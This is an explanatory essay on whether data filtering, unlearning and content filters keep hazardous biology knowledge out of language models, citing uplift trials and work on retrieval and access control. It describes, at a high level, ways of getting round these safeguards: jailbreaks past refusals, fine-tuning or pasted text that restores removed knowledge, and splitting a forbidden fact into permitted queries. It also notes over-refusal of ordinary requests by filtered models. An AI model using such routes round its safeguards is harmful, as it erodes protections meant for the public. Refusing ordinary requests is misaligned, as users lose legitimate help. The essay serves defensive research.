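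They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted held-out medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Method | Smallest model, 113 million parameters | Largest model, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token removal | 0.16 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
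| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

At the largest model size, suppression increased the amount of text required 20-fold, and the advantage grew with every increase in size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every method failed before Glarou and Jaggi's attacks ended. All the amounts are far less than the 85 million tokens that a weakly filtered model needed in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that a little training on journal articles teaches a model their style, which helps it predict them before it has learned much medicine. The ratios also vary between experiments. Token removal lasted about twice as long as document filtering here, but nearly nine times as long in Rathi and Radford's work.

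Another experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows why a low score at release is poor evidence that suppression will last. Training algorithms track running averages of past adjustments, and the researchers shared these averages between ordinary training and suppression. The model scored far lower on medicine when training ended than it did with separate averages, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. Sharing the averages also harmed the model's performance in biology much more.

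Suppression might also make a model worse at using a passage it is shown. To predict a word in a medical article, a model often uses the earlier text, and gradient ascent penalises successful prediction. The model may therefore learn not to use medical context at all. But Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by retraining the model, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to make the forbidden subject hard to learn in the first place. Fine-tuning moves the weights by −η · g, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. For one small step, they show that

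gain in forbidden ability ≤ η · K · ‖g_forbidden‖

apart from a much smaller error term. Here g_forbidden is the part of the gradient that affects the forbidden ability, and K limits how quickly that ability can change as the weights move. Existing unlearning methods lower the ability at release but may leave g_forbidden large. In one test on invented authors whom the model had never read about, a model treated with RMU began with a score of 0.032 for reproducing facts about them, and retraining raised it to 0.257.

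The method shrinks the gradient by making the inputs to certain units in the network strongly negative. Each unit passes its input through a function that is nearly flat in that range, so hardly any gradient gets through. To find the units that respond most, the developer trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text. The developer then trains the original model to give those units strongly negative inputs on such text. In tests on WMDP and on invented authors, the resulting models resisted later learning better than models trained with older unlearning methods.

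Li, Wang and colleagues define the threat as an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and their definition doesn't cover pasted text. Their method could still affect how the model reads such text. A unit with a strongly negative input also produces almost no output, so the sealed units are nearly inactive whenever the model reads about the subject. It would take an open-book test to show whether enough units are inactive to stop the model from using a passage.

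### Teaching falsehoods and teaching refusal

The attempt to teach filtered models falsehoods mostly failed, although Anthropic had earlier reported success with a similar technique on a smaller scale. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their version failed partly because a language model rewrote each paper separately. The errors in different papers were not necessarily consistent, so they may not have formed a belief that a model could learn.

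A consistent set of falsehoods might work better against closed-book questions, but a passage in the prompt would still contradict it. The CL-bench results suggest that models sometimes ignore their prompts, so a model might sometimes answer from the false belief instead of the passage. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment with political leaders, however, the model mostly named whoever the supplied documents named. Deliberate errors would also mislead people with harmless questions, who might have no way of noticing.

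Refusal is a more transparent option, but a filtered model might be bad at it. Earlier research found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity, so a model without medical knowledge might also struggle to recognise a medical question. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models after training them to chat. They fine-tuned each model to decline common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then evaluated it on new examples of both.

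The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. Loss masking, which keeps medical words in the training text but does not train the model to predict them, led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

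Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way, since toxic remarks mostly use words that also appear in harmless text. If they are right, such a model might also refuse harmless requests that contain unfamiliar terms, like a company's product names. Their test would probably not reveal this because its requests are ordinary ones.

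The test also used questions without passages. A model that has learned to refuse unfamiliar medical words may refuse a prompt full of them, which would make refusal useful against supplied text. But the model can still read the passage, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal could let the model use it. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's reading, so it offers more protection against such a jailbreak but also interferes more with legitimate use.

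### What it costs a clinician

Suppose a doctor pastes a new paper about a dangerous virus into a model and asks whether the paper changes how to treat a patient. A filtered model lacks specialist knowledge but can probably still find a fact in the paper, and that remaining help is what makes filtering tolerable. A circuit-broken model may fail to give even that help, although the doctor has a legitimate purpose and already has the text.

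O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use text it is shown can be an advantage when a company keeps control of the model. The company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. If circuit breaking were applied to the same weights, the model couldn't use the database for anyone, and the company would have to keep a second version without circuit breaking.

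Developers can reduce the loss of useful abilities by choosing the training text carefully. If the collection of ordinary text includes plenty of clinical medicine, circuit breaking has to preserve the activations that clinical medicine produces. Zou and colleagues report that results generally improve when both collections match the subjects the developer wants to block and keep. This is harder when the subjects overlap, since a paper on how a virus spreads may be as useful to someone with bad intentions as to a hospital.

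Such fine distinctions may be especially hard to make with filtered models. Rathi and Radford's classifiers separated medical text from other text well, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to block only one of those fields might end up blocking both. Filtering a narrower subject also has a drawback. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering niche topics gives less durable protection than filtering whole fields of science.

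How a model fails also matters to the doctor. A refusal at least makes clear that they need to look elsewhere for the answer, while scrambled activations could produce gibberish or a wrong answer that sounds plausible. Zou and colleagues suggest steering the activations towards refusal instead, but leave this to future work.

General benchmarks show little of this downside. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor losses on benchmarks that included high-school and college biology, but those biology questions came without passages. A more relevant test would compute R twice, once for the forbidden subject and once for neighbouring subjects such as the treatment of infections. A selective defence would bring R close to 0 for the forbidden subject and leave it close to 1 for the neighbouring ones.

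## Does restored knowledge add danger if the text is already public?

Circuit breaking can prevent a model from giving a doctor or a researcher useful help, so it matters how much danger a pasted passage adds. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it may add little. They argue that a model that needs a search tool to answer probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a model than with other available means, in this case the search tool.

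If they are right, the open-book result matters much less than it seems. A filtered model that only passes on search results gives people no information they couldn't already find, even if it answers every question correctly.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how early sceptics made this argument about chatbots in general. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, replies that typing a question and getting all the information put together is starkly different from hunting for the pieces oneself and probably failing. A search engine returns pages, while a model can also pick out the page that matters, explain it in plain words, combine it with others and suggest why an attempt failed. A novice may be unable to do any of this alone.

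Filtering probably affects these kinds of help unequally. A filtered model can still find a stated fact, and it can simplify jargon if the passage gives enough clues. Choosing the right page and diagnosing a failure depend more on background knowledge, which the filter removed. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays an account by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, who said a chatbot he tested was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Such answers might help a novice a lot, since novices often don't know what to ask. But a model that wasn't trained on a subject is less likely to raise such points unless they appear in its sources.

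### An experiment that would decide

To settle the matter, researchers could give three groups of novices the same task and the same search engine. One group would have nothing else, another would also have a filtered model, and the last would have an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model,

U = P(success | search and model) / P(success | search alone)

The footnote implies that U is close to 1 for the filtered model. If U were well above 1, Götting's reply would hold even for a model that knows little about the subject. If U were as high for the filtered model as for the unfiltered one, the filter would not protect against people who can search.

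Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Existing trials don't include a filtered model and only compare search alone with search plus an unfiltered model. They are still informative because an unfiltered model should usually help at least as much as a filtered one.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a gene-therapy virus as the stand-in. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions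 for reaching them.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Given the 6.6% rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise to about 12%.

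The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to the models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. A moderate benefit is thus quite plausible but unproven, while a fivefold one looks very unlikely for these models and this kind of task.

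Other results point the same way. In cell culture, which had the most successes of any task except basic pipetting training, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and significant, though excluding everyone else weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. The models seem to have helped people start tasks more than finish them.

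Wrong answers may be part of the reason. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of unwritten know-how was not the only barrier. Both groups of participants nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what is hard to describe in text.

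The developers of the trial's models may have left out some hazardous text, but they did not filter the models as O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much a model's full knowledge added to a search engine in mid-2025. A filtered model of the same quality would probably have added less, although a model that must look everything up might copy correct details from a source when an ordinary model would get them wrong.

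Adding a filtered model to such a trial would be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeeded with search alone and a model doubled this to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or 750 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary one-sided test. Easier tasks would require fewer people because more participants would succeed, but they would reveal less about the hard parts.

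### When the novice already has the paper

Computer-based tests are cheaper and show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high.

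This is strong evidence against the general claim that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who could use the internet. Participants most often said the models helped most by explaining concepts, followed by finding information. Automated analysis of their written answers suggested instead that correcting major errors helped most, though that estimate is very uncertain. The footnote leaves out all of these kinds of help when it treats the model as a way of reaching the search tool.

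The models gave no visible advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the exercise was based on. Participants without models scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, which Zhang and colleagues regard as statistically similar. They suspect that, because participants already had the paper, the exercise mainly tested how well they could read it, not whether they could find the relevant literature.

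This is the closest published test of the footnote, and it gives the footnote some support, because a model did not help people use the right text once they had it. But the evidence is weak. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and did not give the models the paper, and some models refused to help. The participants also had technical backgrounds and programming experience, so they may have needed less help with reading than other novices.

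Even if the explanation is right, it supports only part of the footnote. It would mean that much of the models' value came from leading people to the right source, which they often can't find alone with a search engine. The danger from a filtered model would then depend on how well it can search a subject whose vocabulary was rare in its training data.

### Stronger models and what uplift means for risk

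A model's good test scores did not lead to clear success in the laboratory for people using it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to o3. Expert questions use precise technical terms and contain the relevant details, whereas a novice has to notice which details matter and then recognise a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, on computer-based tasks, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

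Models have improved since then. By May 2026, the latest ones scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, according to Hindustan Times. Fewer wrong answers should mean more uplift, so the estimate of 1.4 may be too low for current models. But nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with access to its models scored higher on planning tasks than biologists with only the internet, although evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. This matters for the footnote because it suggests that a model can help even people who can already read the literature.

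SFist reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that their chatbots' answers reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm. The companies also acknowledged continuing risks. All three had tightened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Their reassurance has the same weakness as the footnote, because every fact in an answer can be public even if the person asking could not have found the facts and put them together.

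More laboratory skill also doesn't translate directly into more attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift. Few people want to cause an outbreak, and those who do face other obstacles, such as obtaining materials, which the trial supplied. A doubling would still be a large increase in the risk of a catastrophe, but the forecast is a judgement about something nobody has observed.

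### Comparing a model with other models

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights also has to compare the model with those people can already download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made this comparison for OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. They asked how capable it could become in biology and computer security if a skilled and well-funded adversary trained it further for harm. For biology, they also let it browse the web. The biology tests therefore combined retraining with retrieval, and no defence in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments withstood that combination.

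OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The retrained model generally scored higher than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but on most tests at least one of these already came close to gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public without substantially advancing them, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

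The researchers did not retrain the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But comparing each release only with the last can miss a large change that builds up through small gains in capability. The study also measured models' scores, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows that such scores may reveal little about what novices achieve.

It also doesn't show what a thoroughly filtered model could do with a browser. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some of its biology text, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back. Casper and colleagues consider this a case of ineffective filtering. The comparison also raises a problem for filtering in general, because someone who finds a filtered model unhelpful can switch to an equally capable unfiltered one as long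 as such models remain available for download.

### What good source material costs

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that assembling a collection for fine-tuning might take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert effort. If assembling text for a prompt took as much, that would be a serious obstacle for a novice.

The figure is only suggestive, even for fine-tuning. It covers test questions as well as documents, and chemistry and computer security as well as biology. It is also the cost of proxy material rather than truly hazardous documents.

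The $200,000 figure is even less informative about retrieval. Fine-tuning takes a large collection because the model has to learn a subject from it, whereas a prompt needs only the few documents that bear on the question. Dividing the whole $200,000 among the 24,453 biology papers gives a crude average of about $8 a paper, so five papers would cost about $40. The main difficulty is choosing the right five. That takes judgement, and anyone who has it needs the model less. Others may spend a long time on the wrong papers.

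The work of assembling a collection also has to be done only once, and copying it afterward takes almost no effort. Li and colleagues, for example, share the WMDP biology papers with researchers who register for access. O'Brien and colleagues did not release their dataset of filtered pretraining text, as a precaution, although most of their training data came from ordinary web pages. Their caution fits Götting's reply better than their own footnote, because there would be little reason to withhold a collection of text if text were harmless whenever a search engine could find it.

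### Public, scattered and restricted text

O'Brien and colleagues say that retrieval may weaken filtering when harmful information is easy to search for. The footnote's argument is strongest in that case. If a plain question brings up a page that clearly states the answer, a filtered model can repeat it, but the person asking could also read the page themselves.

Much public information is harder to use. It may be spread over many papers, written for specialists, or contradicted elsewhere. The footnote's argument is weakest here, because finding the text is only the first step. A filtered model also struggles with such material, so the danger depends on whether it can use the material better than the novice can. A more capable model probably could, even with the same gaps in its knowledge.

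An ordinary search won't find restricted information, such as unpublished results or a laboratory's internal records, whether a person or a model runs it. An unfiltered model will usually lack this information too, unless the text was public when the model was trained. If a journal withdraws a dangerous paper after training, search engines may stop returning it, but the unfiltered model can still state its contents. Filtering clearly helps in that case, because someone using a filtered model can't retrieve the paper once it is offline.

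The footnote doesn't apply to someone who already holds a restricted document, because they didn't get it from a search tool. For them, the added danger depends on whether a model helps them understand and use the document. The only evidence close to this question is Zhang and colleagues' flawed exercise with the supplied paper.

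## What can be controlled outside the weights?

When someone pastes a restricted document into a hosted model, the company running the model also receives the document and can decline to process it. If the same person pastes it into an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer never finds out. The two models may have identical weights and be equally able to explain the document, but the company controls the software around the hosted model, while the user controls the software around the local one.

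### Five places to check a hosted model

If a company hosts a filtered model and connects it to a search tool, missing knowledge can reach the model through the user's prompt or the search. The company can check the prompt, the model's search query, the document collection, the retrieved passages, and the model's answer.

A classifier can check a pasted passage fairly easily because it can read the hazardous text, but a question is harder to check because it may not name its subject. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the invented authors from TOFU. In the paper's example, a safeguard that screens prompts withheld the profession of an author's father when the question named the author, but revealed it when the question described her only as a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. On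 indirect questions like this one, the prompt screen reduced leaks by only 11.2%, and unlearning with RMU reduced them by 6.7%.

At the next point, the company can block or alter the search query. Turning the query's vector away from a subject makes documents on that subject less likely to come up. *C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates which way to turn it from 20 sample documents on the unwanted subject, and limits the turn to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, to protect other searches. After the change, 90.5% of searches for an unwanted subject still returned at least one document on it in the top five results, down from 94.7%. Other searches got no worse on average. A rival method lowered the rate for unwanted subjects by 48 percentage points, but on a collection of film reviews it also raised the share of unrelated searches that returned unwanted documents by 25 percentage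 points.

Leaving a hazardous document out of the collection is more reliable if the company owns the collection. A company that uses a web search tool can only block certain sites or check each passage before the model sees it. Checking passages doesn't depend on how the query is worded. In Duan and colleagues' comparison, a method that used information about the candidate documents cut unwanted results by 10.75 percentage points without harming other searches. A company that runs its own search has that information, so it has little reason to rely on altered queries alone.

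The last point of control is the model's answer, which Kim and colleagues focus on. In their system, the model drafts an answer, and the system searches a list of forbidden facts for those most similar to the question and the draft. An adapter trained for this task checks whether the draft reveals any of them, and if it does, the model rewrites it. This reduced leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%.

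The method suits a company that has to withhold particular facts about particular people. To use it for weapons knowledge, the company would have to compile a list of hazardous facts, which would be dangerous if stolen. Kim and colleagues train the adapter to distinguish forbidden facts from legitimate content in the user's question, so an answer that explains a pasted passage might get through unless the company trained the adapter differently.

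### Who runs the checks on a downloaded model?

All five checks are programs that run around the model, and anyone who runs a downloaded model decides which of them to use. That person writes the prompt, picks the search tool, fills the document collection, chooses which passages to pass on, and reads the answer directly. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released separate safety models alongside their open models. These help a business that wants to build a safe product, but anyone else can leave them out. O'Brien and colleagues consider refusals and input filters plausible only where people reach a model through an interface that the developer monitors.

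A partial exception is a downloaded model connected to a commercial search engine. The search company still controls its index and can see the queries. It could block some of them, although it may not know whether a person or a model wrote them. A user who has already saved the documents doesn't need the search engine.

Split deployment is one arrangement between hosting and full release. The user's machine runs some layers of the network and the developer's server runs the rest, so the user cannot run the model alone. Casper and colleagues suggest this as a stage before open release, during which the developer can watch for unexpected uses. Split deployment is slow because the two machines have to exchange data for every token, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer also loses this control after releasing all the weights.

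### Why content filters have limits

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge must also filter prompts and answers, since users can otherwise bring the knowledge back by ununlearning. But they expect this filtering to be limited as well, and rely on an earlier paper for the reasons. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function

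f(x) = x if x ∈ P, and x′ otherwise

where P is the set of permitted texts and x′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. The definition assumes that someone can sort texts into permitted and forbidden ones by examining them one at a time. They give two reasons why this fails.

What a text conveys depends on its reader. A message in code is meaningless to most people but clear to anyone who knows the code. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to block a text whenever its reader could turn it back into forbidden content. They also assume that a model can write its answers in any code a user describes. A filter that sees only the answer can't determine which code the user has in mind, and any permitted text stands for a forbidden one in some code. The filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

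This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about how often a real filter fails. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. A company that hosts a model also sees the prompt, where the instructions would have to appear, and the proof doesn't cover filters that examine prompts and answers together. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such filters face a different obstacle when the instructions amount to a program, because no general procedure can determine from a program's text what it will do. The theorem behind this argument applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but predicting what real programs will do is also hard, for example when scanning for viruses.

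The other reason matters more for supplied knowledge. A user can assemble a forbidden text w from permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ by means of a structure S:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

Suppose a company forbids its model to reveal that Ann is Carl's grandmother. In one conversation, a user asks who Ann's daughter is and learns that it is Beth. In another, the same user asks who Beth's son is and learns that it is Carl. Each answer is allowed, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would block neither. The company could also forbid one of these two facts, but other users would then lose access to it, just as they would if it were removed from the weights.

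A user who wants to assemble forbidden information from permitted pieces has to know how the pieces fit together and which ones to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet gives a user no new information, because the user would already need to know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. An expert who lacks one detail therefore gains more from permitted pieces than a novice does. Shumailov and colleagues add that refusals can also leak information, because declining one request among several may show a malicious user which one is worth pursuing.

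When the doctor and the attacker paste in the same virology paper, a filter receives identical text, so it can identify the subject but often not the purpose. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where standard tools include monitoring users and controlling what each of them can access.

### Giving trusted users more

O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing a filtered model with a restricted database for trusted users, and access control would suit this arrangement. The retriever would search the restricted database for a registered virologist and only a general collection for everyone else. The access check compares an account with a list of permissions, so it doesn't have to judge what any text means.

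An outsider who jailbreaks this model gains little restricted knowledge, because the weights contain little of it and the retriever never fetches restricted passages for that account. Someone who steals the weights doesn't get the database. The company can also withdraw one person's access or delete one document without retraining the model.

The virologist may get a worse assistant as a result. Research involves combining papers and noticing what they leave out, which the open-book test didn't cover. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem how well models that can only look up a field's knowledge perform complex real-world tasks, compared with models that have it in their weights. They expect models with the knowledge in their weights to search better, as human experts do, but know of no direct test in large models.

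Alternatively, the company could train a filtered model for general use, then continue training a copy on the withheld text and offer that copy only to registered users. This seems feasible, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up in predicting medical text after fine-tuning. Knowledge localization could produce both versions from one training run if the company saved a copy before erasing the reserved weights. The specialist version would probably be more useful than a filtered model with a database, but its weights would contain the dangerous knowledge, so a theft would do more harm.

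Both arrangements depend on the company identifying trustworthy users and keeping others out of their accounts. The general model can also still read a hazardous passage that an outsider pastes in, so the company needs to keep checking prompts.

### Models that keep their facts in a database

Limited-memory language models keep facts in a database instead of their weights. To look up a fact, the model writes a query that names a subject and a relation, such as "United States" and "capital", and the database returns the answer. In principle, a provider can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry.

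Raeesi and Roed tested a model with 382 million parameters and its own database of 54.6 million facts, and built twelve small databases for comparison. They asked the model about each fact, deleted the fact under all its known names, and asked again. With search off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 trials. The table shows the results with search on.

| Database | Correct before deletion (approximate) | Correct after deletion |
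|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, one entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| Small, facts under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Small, with easily confused facts added | 46% | 7.2% |
| Small, with other entries that share the answer | 33% | 13.6% |

In the last of these databases, the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States but left an entry for the seat of the United States government. The search found that entry, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." The model answered 13.6% of these questions correctly after deletion, compared with a third before, so it still gave about two-fifths as many correct answers. Deletion can also produce a false answer. In the database with easily confused facts, the search found the entry for the country's largest city instead, and the model named New York City as the capital.

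The search settings may account for part of this. When no entry was similar enough to the query, the system returned the closest one anyway, so the model always had something to copy. A system that returned nothing in such cases might leak less, though it would also fail to answer more questions whose answers were still stored. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry close to the unwanted one, which would presumably remove some harmless entries too.

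The audit covered only simple facts in English, in databases of 100 to 240 facts each. A laboratory method doesn't fit into a subject, a relation and an answer, and pieces of it may appear in many documents, so deleting it completely would probably be harder. Raeesi and Roed conclude that whoever administers the database largely determines what the system forgets. Anyone who downloads such a model becomes the administrator and can add whatever they like to the database.

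### What developers say they filter

Restricting access to a database does little good if the weights already contain the same knowledge, so outsiders need to know what developers leave out of training. Shilov and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, citing documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Most developers give few details about this filtering.

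According to the gpt-oss model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters it had already developed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. But the filtered model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

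Anthropic has published an experiment with numbers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data from which a classifier had removed CBRN material. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because

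(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored close to chance, so the experiment can't show how much the filter would lower the score of a model that would otherwise do well on the subject.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, half meant to be hazardous and half meant to be harmless. The most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on all the training data, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by one that needed less. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions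 than models trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. They leave open how much of the removed ability fine-tuning or prompting could restore, and describe the model only as medium-sized.

The phrase "harmful content" can mean different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering for harmful content among its safety measures, but the categories it names are personal data and not-safe-for-work material. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work. A reader who saw only the summary might assume that the developers had tried to remove weapons knowledge.

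Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of the most downloaded open model from each of ten organisations, all released in 2025. The documentation for six of the models mentions choosing training data for safety. IBM's Granite-3.3 has a whole section on it, three models have a paragraph each, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have one to three sentences each. Some of these descriptions concern later fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The documentation for the other four, including DeepSeek-R1, does not mention it, although their developers may have filtered the data without saying so.

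Model cards often leave out how much text a developer removed and how much computation the filtering took, which makes filters hard to compare. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything". She attributes this to competition and worries about copyright. Developers may have a good reason to keep some details private, since an attacker could use a list of removed documents to learn what to look for. That reason doesn't apply to overall figures, such as the share of text removed or a model's scores with and without a passage in the prompt.

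For open-weight models, Casper and colleagues treat data filtering as one of several safeguards, alongside tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release, and methods for tracing copies. They regard retrieval as an unsolved problem, but developers can at least measure the problem before they release a model. Of the ten models in the survey, only gpt-oss came with published tests of what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and in the biology tests it had access to a web browser.
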